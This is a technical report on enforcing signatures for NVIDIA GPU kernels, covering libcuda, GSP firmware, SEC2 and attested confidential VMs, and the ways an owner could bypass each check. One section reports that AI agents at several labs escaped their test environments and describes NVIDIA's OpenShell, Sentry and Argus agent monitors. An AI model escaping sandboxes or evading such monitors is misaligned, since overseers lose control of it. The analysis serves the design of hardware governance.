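*LibreCUDA* aims to replace the CUDA driver interface so that CUDA code can run without NVIDIA's proprietary runtime. It calls NVIDIA's kernel-mode driver through `ioctl`, uploads cubins to the GPU and launches them through the command queue. A program that uses LibreCUDA would therefore bypass a signature check in libcuda, but not one in the kernel-mode driver, which LibreCUDA needs for its setup.

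tinygrad, a machine-learning framework, has two separate runtimes for NVIDIA hardware. According to tinygrad's *Runtimes*, the one named CUDA works on any NVIDIA GPU that supports CUDA, while the one named NV supports the Ampere and Ada generations. The narrower list fits a runtime that writes hardware commands itself and so depends on details of each generation.

Mesa's NVK can replace both halves of NVIDIA's driver when paired with Nouveau, the kernel-mode driver included in Linux that it normally runs on. NVK implements Vulkan, a standard interface for graphics and computing, so it doesn't run existing CUDA programs. An owner who has such programs would find it easier to keep NVIDIA's driver and rebuild the open half. NVK is still good evidence that the GPU accepts work from a driver NVIDIA didn't write. On recent GPUs, though, Nouveau has to load NVIDIA's signed GSP firmware, which the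 owner can't rebuild.

### Secure boot and driver signing

With Secure Boot, the machine's firmware verifies the boot loader before running it, and the boot loader verifies the operating system's kernel. The kernel can then reject any driver without an accepted signature. This would stop an attacker who gains administrator rights from simply loading a rebuilt driver. Whether it would also stop the machine's owner depends on who holds the keys.

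| Component | Who normally signs it | What the owner can usually do |
|---|---|---|
| Boot loader | Microsoft, whose keys come with most PCs and servers | Install other keys or turn Secure Boot off |
| Linux kernel | The company or project that distributes it | Build another one and add a key for it |
| NVIDIA's kernel-mode driver on Linux | The distributor, or the owner | Sign a modified build |
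| NVIDIA's kernel-mode driver on Windows | Microsoft | Turn off Secure Boot and use a test mode |
| libcuda | Linux normally requires no signature | Replace the file |

Linux machine owners routinely sign drivers themselves. An installer that compiles NVIDIA's driver on the machine often creates a signing key and asks the owner to approve it at the next restart. The owner can use the same key to sign a modified driver.

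libcuda is in the last row because it is an ordinary library. Linux can check signatures on such files, but an administrator has to turn the feature on and choose the keys. LibreCUDA and tinygrad show that protecting this one file wouldn't be enough anyway. The rule would have to cover every program that can open the GPU's device files.

To enforce signature checks against a server's owner, the maker would have to ship the machine with keys that the owner can't change, as game console makers do. Someone outside the hospital would then have to approve every operating system kernel and driver update. The checks would also have to cover virtual machines, because a host can assign a whole GPU to a guest system that runs its own driver.

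Even then, the signature check would run on the server rather than the GPU, so an owner could avoid it by moving the GPU to a different server. This is easy with a plug-in card but harder with the large modules in many AI systems. The GPU would work in the new server unless it could identify the host controlling it and reject unapproved hosts.

### Direct3D 12's check on shaders

Windows has checked GPU programs at load time for years, which gives some evidence of how developers respond to such a check. The check is part of Direct3D 12, Microsoft's interface for graphics and computing on GPUs. Microsoft's compiler translates Direct3D 12 GPU programs, called shaders, into DXIL, an intermediate format that plays much the same role as PTX. A validator then examines the DXIL and, if it follows the rules, writes a hash into the file.

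By default, the Direct3D runtime recomputes the hash of every shader an application loads and compares it with the one in the file, according to Microsoft's *Open Sourcing DXIL Validator Hash* (2024). The GPU maker's driver then translates the DXIL into machine code, so the hash doesn't cover the code the GPU executes.

The hash is a modified version of the old MD5 hash function and uses no secret key, so anyone who has the algorithm can alter a shader and compute a matching hash. The runtime's only assurance that a shader had passed validation was that Microsoft hadn't published the algorithm. Microsoft's *Validator Hashing*, the specification for the current behaviour, calls this assumption weak and notes that others had already posted the algorithm on GitHub.

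Most of these people were developers with practical problems. Some wanted to compile shaders on Linux or macOS, where Microsoft's tools were poor or missing. Others had debugging tools that rewrite shaders, or compatibility software that translates shaders from other formats while a program runs. Validation was too slow for some of these uses, but the runtime would have rejected shaders without a valid hash.

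In July 2024, Microsoft announced that it would publish the hashing code. Publication removed little protection, because the algorithm was already available and Microsoft had never intended it as a security feature. Developers no longer had to reverse-engineer it. A larger change came on 30 January 2025, when Microsoft's *Agility SDK 1.716.0-preview & 1.615-retail* (2025) announced an official way to skip the check. The runtime now treats the hash field as follows:

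| Value in the hash field | What the runtime does |
|---|---|
| An ordinary hash | Recomputes it and compares |
| `BYPASS`, the byte 01 repeated 16 times | Skips the comparison if the shader uses released features |
| `PREVIEW_BYPASS`, the byte 02 repeated 16 times | Accepts the shader only in developer mode with experimental shader features on |
| All zeros | Rejects the shader, with a temporary exception for some older previews |

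Microsoft's debugging layer runs the validator on bypassed shaders by default, but it only reports errors and doesn't stop the application from creating the shader. For developers who don't use the bypass, the hash still catches accidental corruption and shaders that skipped validation by mistake.

Direct3D isn't a fair test of cryptographic signatures, since Microsoft never tried to stop a determined owner from bypassing the check. Requiring a private key would have prevented outsiders from computing valid hashes, but it would also have blocked the compatibility software, which creates new shaders on the user's machine and needs them before Microsoft could sign them. Triton and `torch.compile` pose the same problem for CUDA, probably on a larger scale.

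### NVIDIA's platform for AI agents

In September 2026, NVIDIA launched a security product that runs on separate hardware and monitors the software on a server. It checks how AI agents and host programs behave, but none of its published functions checks GPU kernels.

In *NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform*, NVIDIA (2026) says it launched the platform because agents at several AI labs had escaped from their test environments. The platform's first layer, OpenShell, runs on the CPU and sandboxes each agent, restricting its files, processes and outgoing requests. In *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*, Mascellino (2026) explains that Sentry is an optional second layer. It runs on a BlueField-4, a network card with its own processors, and can isolate an agent within milliseconds.

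Sentry inspects the traffic between an agent and the AI model it uses. NVIDIA (2026), in *Inside NVIDIA Sentry*, adds that it also examines the host's memory for signs of tampering. The component that does this is Argus, and NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* lists what it reports:

- Argus computes SHA-256 hashes of the programs that run on the host and the libraries they load. It raises a high-severity alert if a program or library differs from the one in the original container image.
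- It reports each driver that Linux loads, including the driver's name, size and origin.
- For GPUs, it reports the make, model and serial number, the connections between devices, performance figures, and which programs use which GPU.

NVIDIA hasn't defined every field in the GPU reports, but their stated purposes are inventory and performance monitoring, with no mention of GPU kernels, cubins or launches.

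Argus may cover some GPU code indirectly, because the hash of an executable file also covers any fatbinary inside it. Altering `vadd` on disk would change the hash of the program that contains it. The hash doesn't cover code that Triton compiles later, or changes that an attacker makes in memory after the program starts.

Argus could also help a hospital notice a replaced driver. A modified libcuda would appear as a library with an unexpected hash. A modified kernel-mode driver would be harder to recognise because the documented driver report contains no hash. The report does include Linux's warning flags, one of which marks drivers without a valid signature, but a driver that the owner has signed with an accepted key wouldn't set that flag.

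The operator of the BlueField card configures Argus and supplies the list of approved programs. If the hospital operates the card, the regulator has to trust the hospital's configuration. If the regulator operates it, Argus could provide evidence about the host, but the GPU would still accept work from whatever driver was running.

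## Checking signatures in the GPU System Processor firmware

An owner can rebuild the kernel-mode driver and replace libcuda, but can't replace the GSP's firmware with their own, because the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. A signature check for GPU kernels would therefore be much harder to remove from the GSP than from the host. NVIDIA could also add the check to GPUs it has already sold, since the firmware comes with the driver and the GPU reloads it at every start.

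GPU kernels don't pass through the GSP on their way to the SMs. The firmware could verify any code that the host submits to it, but the host could run other code without submitting it.

### How a Hopper or Blackwell GPU starts

The boot chain begins in read-only memory (ROM), which nobody can change after NVIDIA makes the chip. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the chain for nova-core, an open-source NVIDIA driver that is still under development. Gu and colleagues add details from the H100:

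1. At power-on, the FSP starts from its ROM without waiting for the CPU. The ROM verifies the FSP's own firmware. Some servers also have an external security chip that verifies the same firmware.
2. The kernel-mode driver reads a status register until the FSP is ready.
3. The driver sends the FSP a chain-of-trust message. It gives the address in host memory of the next piece of firmware, the FMC, along with a SHA-384 hash, a 3,072-bit RSA public key and a signature.
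4. The FSP copies the FMC, verifies its signature and starts it.
5. The FMC copies GSP-RM, the main GSP firmware, into GPU memory. It verifies this copy and starts the GSP at the first instruction.

Gu and colleagues expand FMC as "First Mutable Code", the first code on the GSP that NVIDIA can replace with an update. The driver first puts both images in host memory, where they could be changed after being checked but before being used. Copying them out of host memory before verifying them avoids this time-of-check to time-of-use gap. A check on GPU kernels should also copy the code before verifying it.

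In step 3, the driver supplies the public key as well as the signature. If the FSP accepted any key, an owner could generate a new key pair, sign modified firmware and send the matching public key. The FSP must therefore compare the key with something the owner can't change, such as a hash in ROM or fuses, although the Linux documentation doesn't mention this comparison.

### Ampere and the role of SEC2

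On Ampere, the driver has to manage several more stages. It takes signed start-up code from the VBIOS, the boot firmware on the graphics card, and runs it to set up a protected region of GPU memory. It then loads a program named Booter onto SEC2, whose ROM verifies it. According to the Linux patch series *gpu: nova-core: process and prepare more firmwares to boot GSP* (Courbot, 2025), Booter loads a small bootloader onto the GSP, and this bootloader verifies and loads GSP-RM. The driver can't skip Booter, because only signed code with the highest privilege level can load code onto the GSP.

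Sources differ on SEC2's role in later generations. The Linux kernel documentation states that SEC2 plays no part in starting the GSP on Hopper and Blackwell. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* gives the H100's order as FSP, GSP and then SEC2, which is consistent with the documentation if SEC2 starts after the GSP. But Gu and colleagues found driver code suggesting that, from Blackwell on, SEC2 can also start the GSP. The Linux documentation may cover only the route that nova-core uses.

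NVIDIA is unlikely to say soon which processor starts the GSP. When a user asked about SEC2 and the copy engines in another thread, *About CE and SEC2*, the reply was that "we do not document these further". A designer can work without knowing this, as long as every route for starting the GSP requires the same firmware.

### Old firmware with a valid signature

If NVIDIA released a version of GSP-RM that checks signatures on GPU kernels, an owner could avoid the check by keeping the previous driver and loading the previous firmware, which also has a valid NVIDIA signature.

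The usual way to block old firmware is to store a minimum version number in the chip's fuses, which NVIDIA can raise but nobody can lower. Ampere GPUs may already have a similar mechanism. Courbot's patches query the hardware to determine which signature to insert into the Booter file, probably because the right one depends on a version number in the fuses. To block old versions of GSP-RM on GPUs already in use, NVIDIA would have to raise the number on each of them. An owner could avoid this by not installing the update that raises it, at least until some new software required that update. NVIDIA could set the higher number on new GPUs at the factory.

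### What the attestation report measures

A regulator could also ask for evidence that a GPU started with the right firmware. A user outlines the steps on Hopper in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* The verifying program sends a fresh random number so nobody can replay an old report. The driver then requests signed measurements from the GSP, and the program compares them with NVIDIA's reference values for the driver and the VBIOS. The results listed in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* include the driver and VBIOS versions and a single field showing whether the measurements match.

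The driver measurements probably describe the GSP firmware in the driver package, because the GPU cannot reliably inspect the kernel-mode driver on the host. If so, an owner could rebuild the kernel-mode driver and still pass the measurement check. This would be a problem for a signature check in the host driver, but not for one in the GSP.

The measurements also depend on the hardware. Some Hopper GPUs failed attestation after a diagnostic tool had permanently disabled a faulty memory channel. NVIDIA explained that the repair changed the measurements and that drivers before r550.127.05 did not recognise the new values. A regulator would therefore need a way to investigate failures before treating them as cheating.

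None of the measurements covers a customer's GPU kernels. With a check in GSP-RM, an attestation report could show that the GPU had started with the checker, and a reader could infer that the checker's rules applied. But that inference holds only until the next reset, when the owner could load older firmware unless the fuses prevented it.

### What reaches the GSP after boot

Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* quotes NVIDIA as saying that the driver's resource manager is now split between the CPU and the GSP.

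The kernel-mode driver and the GSP exchange messages through a pair of queues in host memory. The driver puts commands in one queue, and the GSP returns results and reports events through the other. Gu and colleagues found 63 slots in each queue and extracted the codes of 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's development kit. An error log in another forum thread, Tianxiang's *rpcRmApiFree_GSP*, shows one of these commands failing when the driver asked the GSP to free a resource and timed out waiting for the answer.

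In confidential computing mode, the GSP also encrypts reports of memory faults for the driver and moves small amounts of data between the driver and protected GPU memory. Gu and colleagues counted 4,394 such transfers over the lifetime of one virtual machine. The kernel-mode driver makes these transfers for its own purposes, so they aren't evidence that user code passes through the GSP.

| Activity | What carries it out |
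|---|---|
| Initialising the GPU and reporting its memory layout | GSP |
| Creating and freeing channels and other resources | GSP, at the kernel-mode driver's request |
| Delivering memory faults in confidential computing mode | GSP |
| Writing page tables | Host driver, directly or through a copy engine |
| Copying GPU kernels to the GPU | Copy engines, at libcuda's request |
| Launching GPU kernels | libcuda and the GPU's command hardware |

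A new check in the GSP could inspect everything in the first three rows with little extra work, but the items in the last three rows determine which instructions the SMs execute.

### GPUs that can run without GSP firmware

On some GPUs, an owner could avoid a signature check in GSP-RM by not loading that firmware. NVIDIA's Linux driver has a setting, `NVreg_EnableGpuFirmware=0`, that makes the CPU do the GSP's work. NVIDIA's manual for driver 575 documents this setting, and the manual for driver 595 describes a FreeBSD equivalent.

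Whether the setting works depends on the kernel-mode driver. NVIDIA offers an open version, which it says depends on the GSP, and an older proprietary one. The proprietary version supports Turing, Ampere, Ada and Hopper, but only the open version supports Blackwell and later generations. Confidential computing also requires the open version. NVIDIA announced in 2024 that Grace Hopper, which combines a Hopper GPU with an NVIDIA CPU, requires it too.

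| GPU | Kernel-mode driver | Can it run without GSP-RM? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, Ampere and Ada | Open or proprietary | Yes, with the proprietary driver |
| Hopper | Open or proprietary | Unclear |
| Hopper in confidential computing mode, and Grace Hopper | Open only | No |
| Blackwell and later | Open only | No |

Two user reports illustrate opposite cases in this table. In *Driver 580 GSP firmware crash (Xid 120/154) on RTX 3070 Mobile*, the owner of an Ampere laptop fixed a crash by installing an older proprietary driver and turning off the GSP firmware. In *5070 vs. GSP firmware*, the owner of a Blackwell card wanted to do the same but learned that it was impossible.

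The manuals list no exception for an ordinary H100, but they don't confirm that the setting works on one. A designer who wants to cover Hopper should run the easy test on a real card before relying on the GSP. If the setting works, NVIDIA would have to block it in hardware or in firmware that starts earlier, because the owner controls the driver that reads it.

### A signature check in the GSP

A design for Blackwell could work as follows, with `vadd` as the example:

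1. libcuda passes the cubin and its signature to the kernel-mode driver, which sends the GSP a new "load code" command.
2. The GSP copies both into memory that the host can't write to.
3. It hashes the copy and verifies the signature with a public key built into GSP-RM.
4. It places the machine code in a protected part of GPU memory and returns the address.
5. The GPU refuses to run instructions from anywhere else.

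The first three steps need only new firmware. The GSP already does something similar in confidential computing mode, where it copies encrypted data from host memory, decrypts it and writes it to protected memory. The largest of these transfers that Gu and colleagues measured was 4,096 bytes, so an 80-kilobyte cubin would take about 20. A command for larger transfers would be more practical.

NVIDIA signs the firmware with its key, and the approver signs the GPU kernels with a different key. If GSP-RM contains the approver's public key, the owner can't replace that key without invalidating NVIDIA's signature. This arrangement requires NVIDIA's cooperation. For example, a hospital that wants to protect its own code could not install its own checker in the GSP, and would need NVIDIA to provide a secure way to register the hospital's key.

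Step 4 is awkward because the bytes would no longer match the signature if libcuda filled in any addresses before submission. Either the GSP would have to fill them in, which means adding a loader to the firmware, or the signer would have to produce code that works at any address. The scheme would not cover PTX unless someone signed the translated code.

The protected memory is less of an obstacle, because NVIDIA's GPUs already deny the host access to parts of their memory. When nova-core requests a map of GPU memory from the GSP, the reply marks regions that the firmware has reserved and regions with hardware-enforced access restrictions. But NVIDIA doesn't document whether the SMs can fetch instructions from a region that the host can't write to. If they can't, step 4 would need new hardware as well.

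The cloud company that rents the hospital its server can't read or alter the encrypted commands in the command queue, but Gu and colleagues found that it can change the queue's unprotected read and write pointers. This might let it repeat, reorder or drop commands. Loading the same code twice does no harm, but dropping a command that withdraws approval would leave the old code available. The hospital's software should therefore wait for an authenticated reply before treating the approval as withdrawn.

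### Why the host can go around it

The owner can defeat step 5 on current GPUs. Suppose the GSP has verified `vadd` and placed it at physical address *A*, and the page tables translate the virtual address *V* into *A*. The owner then copies an unsigned GPU kernel into an ordinary data buffer at physical address *B*. There are two ways to run it:

- The owner writes a QMD that gives the buffer's own virtual address as the start of the code.
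- The owner leaves the QMD alone and changes the page tables so that *V* leads to *B*.

In both cases, the SMs run the unsigned code, because they can execute any memory they can read. Even if the GSP could read the QMD, it would not detect the second method, because *V* is still the approved address.

The second method works because the host writes the GPU's page tables. *gpu: nova-core: Add memory management support* (Fernandes, 2026), a series of patches from an NVIDIA engineer, adds host code that allocates GPU memory and builds and reads the page tables. It supports one page table format for older GPUs and another for Hopper and later. The patches get the memory map from the GSP, but the host decides what to map where.

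NVIDIA's existing driver does this too. Gu and colleagues describe how, on the H100, the memory driver sends page-table entries in commands to a copy engine, which writes them to GPU memory. In confidential computing mode, the driver encrypts these commands to protect them from the cloud company, but it still chooses the entries. On Windows, according to Microsoft's *GpuMmu model*, the operating system's video memory manager instead allocates and updates the page tables, and the GPU maker's driver supplies the hardware format. Both run on the host.

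The kernel-mode driver can also access GPU memory more directly. A later version of Fernandes's patches uses a movable one-megabyte window through which the CPU can read and write GPU memory. The code rejects addresses outside the permitted range, but the driver is open source, so an owner can remove that check. Only a hardware restriction would protect *A* from such writes.

### Controlling every channel

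NVIDIA could close these routes by adding hardware that lets the SMs fetch instructions only from approved memory. Without such hardware, the GSP would have to control everything that could direct an SM to other code:

- It would write all the page tables, so the host would have to ask for each change.
- It would keep the channels' pushbuffers and GPFIFO queues where the host can't write to them.
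- It would decode every submission, look up the code address and start the work itself.
- It would block the host's direct window into GPU memory.
- It would disable launches that the GPU starts itself, or find some other way to check them.

The GSP would have to inspect launches as well as take over the page tables. It could map the approved code as read-only, but applications also need memory for data, and an SM can execute instructions from there. Inspecting launches would move the kernel-mode driver's submission check onto the GPU, where the owner can't edit it but a small processor has to run it.

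Confidential computing mode includes some of the necessary hardware, a firewall that hides most of the GPU's control registers from the host. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading the whole 16-megabyte register window of an H100 in 4-byte steps. With the mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a value other than zero or an error code. With it on, 0.02% did (1,042 locations). They tested only reads, and a register that returns zero can still accept writes, as the doorbell does, so the scan can't show how many registers a host could still use to control the GPU.

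This mode also restricts which memory the SMs can access. Once a compute engine has used protected memory, the GPU blocks it from other memory and reports a fault if it tries to access any. That is close to what step 5 needs, but the protected memory holds the application's data as well as its code, so an application could still put unsigned instructions there as data and run them. SEC2's authenticated commands don't protect against the owner either, whose virtual machine holds the key.

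### What firmware could restrict on its own

The GSP is better suited to controlling whether a GPU may be used at all. GSP-RM could block channel creation unless the owner has a valid licence.

A licence that expires needs a clock the owner can't change, and the host's clock won't do. The GSP could count running time itself:

1. At each start, the GSP generates a random number and gives it to the host with the GPU's identity.
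2. A licence server signs both together with an allowance, such as 500 hours.
3. The GSP verifies the signature and counts down the allowance with the GPU's own timer.
4. When the allowance runs out, the GSP refuses new channels and closes the existing ones.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing a licence after resetting the GPU. The server should deduct the full 500 hours when it issues the licence. The owner would then lose any unused hours in a reset, which might be annoying after a power failure but would not give them extra hours.

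The scheme works only if the host can't create a channel without the GSP. On GPUs that can run with GSP firmware disabled, the CPU creates channels itself, so the hardware evidently allows it. NVIDIA would have to lock the relevant registers when it introduced the licence. There seems to be no public evidence on whether Blackwell already locks them.

NVIDIA also has a system for changing a GPU's settings without new firmware. The FSP holds these settings, which the Linux kernel documentation calls "knobs". They control features such as memory error correction, confidential computing mode and NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. Each knob has an active value for the current boot and a persistent value for later boots. A "licence required" knob would fit this system, provided only the regulator or NVIDIA could turn it off. A limit on NVLink might also be useful, because it would make large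 training runs harder without any need to inspect GPU kernels.

A licence can limit how long a GPU runs or how many GPUs work closely together, but these restrictions apply to every program alike, so a licensed owner can still run any GPU kernel. The GSP could also log the hash of each GPU kernel that the host submits by updating a running value *R* to H(*R* ‖ H(*M*)) for each new piece of code *M*. If a signed report included *R*, the owner couldn't later remove an entry from the log. But the log would omit any code that the owner never submitted.

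Signed firmware can also have bugs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked* reports that modders removed a firmware-imposed performance limit from older GeForce cards in October 2026. GSP-RM is an attractive target because it accepts many types of command, and a regulator has to assume that the host sending them is hostile. A bug in any command handler might let the owner take control of the GSP and switch off the check. Attestation might not reveal this, since the GPU would still have started with approved firmware. Putting the checker in a small, separate program with few commands would reduce the risk, if the hardware could isolate it from the rest of GSP-RM.

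### What the check would cost

NVIDIA doesn't publish the GSP's speed at hashing or verifying signatures, so any estimate has to rest on assumptions. Suppose the GSP runs at 1 GHz and needs 20 clock cycles to hash each byte, which gives 50 megabytes per second. A hardware hash unit, if the GSP has one or NVIDIA adds one, might reach 1 gigabyte per second. Suppose also that verifying an RSA signature takes 1 millisecond, and that a command and its reply take 0.05 milliseconds. For code of *n* bytes and a hashing speed of *h* bytes per second, the total in seconds is:

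*T* = 0.00005 + *n*/*h* + 0.001

| Code to load | Hashing in software | Hashing in hardware |
|---|---|---|
| `vadd`, 512 bytes | 1.1 ms | 1.1 ms |
| One entry from Triton's cache, 80 kilobytes | 2.7 ms | 1.1 ms |
| A large library, assumed to be 200 megabytes | 4.0 s | 0.2 s |

Copying the code takes additional time, but the driver already has to do that today. The delay would hardly matter for a single GPU kernel. The Triton version of `vadd` needs up to 72 binaries on an H100, and checking all of them would take about 0.2 seconds if each were 80 kilobytes. Compiling them would almost certainly take longer. The large library is a problem only with software hashing, and lazy loading would spread out the delay if the signer provided a separate hash for each GPU kernel.

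Repeating the full check at every launch would be far too slow. `vadd` runs for about 11 microseconds, so a program that runs it continuously launches it about 90,000 times per second. Each check takes 1.1 milliseconds, so the GSP could check only about 900 launches per second, and the program would run at roughly 1% of its normal speed.

The GSP could instead look up the code address in a list of approved code, with no new hash or signature. If the host waited for each reply, the 0.05-millisecond exchange would limit `vadd` to 20,000 launches per second, about a fifth of its normal rate. If the host sent commands without waiting and each lookup took 5 microseconds of the GSP's time, the GSP could handle 200,000 launches per second. That is enough for `vadd`, although the lookups would occupy the GSP for almost half its time.

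Checking one program as it loads could also delay another program's launches. If each launch took one of the 63 slots in the command queue, the `vadd` program would fill the queue in 0.7 milliseconds. A single signature verification for another program takes longer than that under these assumptions, and hashing the large library in software would block the queue for four seconds. NVIDIA would have to let the GSP interrupt long checks to handle launches, or run the checks on a separate processor. CUDA graphs would reduce the number of messages, but the GSP would have to keep each checked graph where neither the host nor a running GPU kernel could change it.

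## Checking signatures in an attested virtual machine

An owner can replace a signature checker in the host driver and bypass one in the GSP. If the checker ran beside the driver in a protected virtual machine, an outsider could detect whether the owner had replaced it.

The arrangement needs a CPU that can run confidential virtual machines, such as an AMD model with SEV-SNP or an Intel model with TDX. The CPU protects the virtual machine's memory, so the host's operating system and administrators can't read or alter it. It also hashes the virtual machine's starting contents and signs a report of the hash. Both halves of NVIDIA's driver run inside the virtual machine, and a signature checker could too. The host assigns the whole GPU to this virtual machine, and the GPU's confidential computing mode protects the GPU's side.

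### How the virtual machine and the GPU agree on keys

The kernel-mode driver opens a session with the GSP using SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating devices. The two sides carry out a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which gives them the same secret even though the host can read the messages between them. Gu and colleagues found that an H100 and its driver derive 44 keys from this secret:

| Processor | Keys | What the keys protect |
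|---|---|---|
| GSP | 6 | Commands and replies, small memory transfers and fault reports |
| SEC2 | 6 | Data and commands sent to SEC2, with separate pairs for the user-mode driver, the kernel-mode driver and memory erasure |
| Copy engines | 32 | Larger transfers, with four keys for each of eight engines |

The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts data and puts it in a staging buffer in ordinary host memory. A copy engine then fetches the data, decrypts it and writes it to a protected region of GPU memory. The data is unencrypted there, so the SMs can work on it at normal speed.

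*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a company white paper, explains how this guards against tampering. The encryption method, AES-GCM, adds an authentication tag (a kind of MAC), so decryption fails if the host changes the data. The sender and receiver also each keep a message count that feeds into the encryption. If the host resends an old message, the count used to encrypt it no longer matches the receiver's, so the tag check fails.

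Blackwell GPUs are also designed to encrypt the PCIe link between the CPU and GPU, so they no longer need staging buffers. Gu and colleagues report that driver 590 still supported only staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell. Link encryption would complicate a checker that relies on holding the keys, because the hardware would encrypt whatever the virtual machine sent.

### Authenticated commands and work launch channels

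SEC2 checks the HMAC tag on each group of commands before it executes them. The commands can stay readable in host memory because the tag only has to reveal changes.

NVIDIA's driver for unified virtual memory, which moves data between host and GPU memory as programs need it, uses SEC2 to set up other channels. At start-up, tagged commands create 16 pairs of channels whose queues are in protected GPU memory. Each pair has a work launch channel and a second channel that confirms launches. An update to the GPU's page tables then proceeds as follows:

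1. The driver encrypts the update and a short set of launch commands, and puts both in the staging buffer.
2. The work launch channel runs fixed commands that SEC2 verified during setup. These decrypt the launch commands into protected memory.
3. The launch commands decrypt the update, put it in a protected queue and start a copy engine on it.
4. The confirmation channel returns the work launch channel to its fixed commands, ready for the next update.

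SEC2 authenticates the setup, and the copy engines' encryption protects the work that follows. A signature check in SEC2 would therefore miss most of that work unless NVIDIA sent all of it through SEC2 again.

### What the H100 experiments found

Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, worked on a server with AMD CPUs and eight H100s. They assigned one GPU to a confidential virtual machine and tested two setups, with drivers from the 550 and 570 branches. They added logging to NVIDIA's open drivers, triggered memory faults on purpose, and read the staging buffers from the host, as an attacker would. They identified six paths between the virtual machine and the GPU:

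| Path | Protection | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Encrypted contents | Headers are readable, and the host can change queue pointers |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Encrypted data | Timing gives away large transfers |
| GPU memory faults | Encrypted reports | The host can tell when a fault occurs |
| Unified virtual memory | HMAC tags for setup, then encryption | SEC2's queue pointers and completion signals are unprotected |
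| Memory erasure | HMAC tags | Commands are readable, and the host can alter completion signals |
| CUDA | Not directly observable | Unknown |

On the path to the GSP, for example, an attacker could find the exposed information through a table in host memory that lists the physical address of every queue slot. The table's first entry is the table's own address, so an attacker can scan memory in steps of 4,096 bytes until they find a page that begins with its own address. They can then use the addresses in the table to find the readable headers.

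Most of these weaknesses reveal activity but don't let the host insert code. The weakness in SEC2's queue is the most relevant to code integrity because the host could redirect SEC2 to different commands. The researchers expect the HMAC check to stop any commands the host has modified. The host could also try to reuse an old command with a valid tag, and the experiments don't show whether SEC2 would reject it.

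The CUDA path matters most for GPU kernels, but the account of it is inferred because libcuda is closed source. The researchers wrote a small CUDA program and replaced OpenSSL, the cryptography library that libcuda uses, with a version that logged its calls. They saw libcuda fetch its own keys for SEC2 and the copy engines. They reasoned that a copy engine decrypts the machine code of GPU kernels, and that SEC2 or a similar processor verifies and decrypts each QMD and its arguments. The command queues would also need to be encrypted or placed in protected memory.

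*Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood* (Delignat-Lavaud and Rogers, 2023), a set of slides from an NVIDIA talk, broadly supports this description. The slides list a secure work launch path for command buffers and CUDA kernels, but they don't confirm which processor checks a QMD.

### What the tag proves about a GPU kernel

Suppose a regulator has signed `vadd`. A hospital also writes `vmul`, an unapproved program that multiplies the numbers instead of adding them. The hospital sends both programs to the GPU from its confidential virtual machine. Meanwhile, an administrator at the cloud company tries to insert a copy of `vadd` into the staging buffer.

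| What arrives at the GPU | Is the authentication tag valid? | Is there a valid signature from the regulator? |
|---|---|---|
| `vadd` from the hospital | Yes | Yes |
| `vmul` from the hospital | Yes | No |
| `vadd` from the administrator | No | Yes |

The GPU checks only the tag, so it runs `vmul` and rejects the administrator's copy of an approved program. This is what the hospital wants, because nobody else can send work to its GPU. It does not help the regulator, because the tag shows only which virtual machine sent the code. A signature would show who approved the code, regardless of who delivers it.

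### Adding a measured checker

A checker inside the virtual machine could connect the two. If the driver sends only code that the checker has accepted, and an outsider can confirm that both are running, then a valid tag also implies approval. The steps would be:

1. The regulator approves an image of the virtual machine, containing the operating system, NVIDIA's driver, the checker and the regulator's public key. It records the hash that the CPU should report for this image.
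2. The CPU starts the virtual machine and signs a report of its measured contents. A verifier compares the report with the approved hash and also checks the GPU's attestation report.
3. When an application loads `vadd`, the checker copies the code to memory that the application can't change and verifies the signature.
4. The driver encrypts and tags the verified copy and sends it to the GPU.

NVIDIA would have to change libcuda for this to work. libcuda currently runs inside the application and fetches the session keys, so a hostile application could read them and tag its own commands. The keys and command queues would have to move to a part of the virtual machine that applications can't access, such as the kernel-mode driver. The checker would also have to control launches and page tables, because the SMs can execute instructions from a data buffer.

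The virtual machine could also contain the trusted compiler that Triton and `torch.compile` need. The measurement would cover the compiler, so the checker could accept any code the compiler produced from approved source code.

### Making the owner use the approved image

A hospital can protect itself by refusing to send patient data to a virtual machine with the wrong measurement. The regulator has a harder task, because the owner can choose not to use the approved virtual machine.

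The easiest way to avoid the signature check is to turn off confidential computing mode. A small memory chip attached to the GPU stores this setting, and a change takes effect at the next reset. The reset erases the session keys and the protected memory, so the hospital's data stays safe, but afterwards the GPU accepts ordinary unauthenticated work. To prevent this, NVIDIA would have to lock the mode on, for example with a fuse or a setting that only the regulator could change.

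The owner could also leave the mode on and start a different virtual machine. In NVIDIA's documented process, the GPU proves its identity to the virtual machine, but the virtual machine doesn't have to prove anything to the GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that CUDA programs may run only after successful attestation. However, NVIDIA explains in older release notes for Hopper that the driver waits for a "GPU-Ready" bit, which users can set manually. An owner could therefore skip attestation.

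Someone has to withhold something the hardware's owner needs until the virtual machine's measurement is correct. For example, a company with a valuable AI model could withhold the model's decryption key. This wouldn't restrict a hardware owner who trains their own model, so in that case the GPU itself would have to block work until the measurement is correct.

NVIDIA could make the GSP require the CPU's signed report before completing the key exchange. The report would need to include a hash of the driver's public value from that exchange. Otherwise, the owner could obtain a genuine report from an approved virtual machine and present it while negotiating keys from another one. The GSP would also need an up-to-date list of approved measurements, since every change to the operating system or driver changes the measurement.

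The owner must also be unable to replace the driver after the virtual machine starts. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the virtual machine's operating system checks driver signatures, but an administrator of that system may be able to add accepted keys, as on an ordinary server. The CPU's launch measurement wouldn't reveal a later replacement, because it covers only the starting contents. The approved image would have to either block new drivers and deny the owner administrator rights, or record every driver it loads in a log that the verifier checks.

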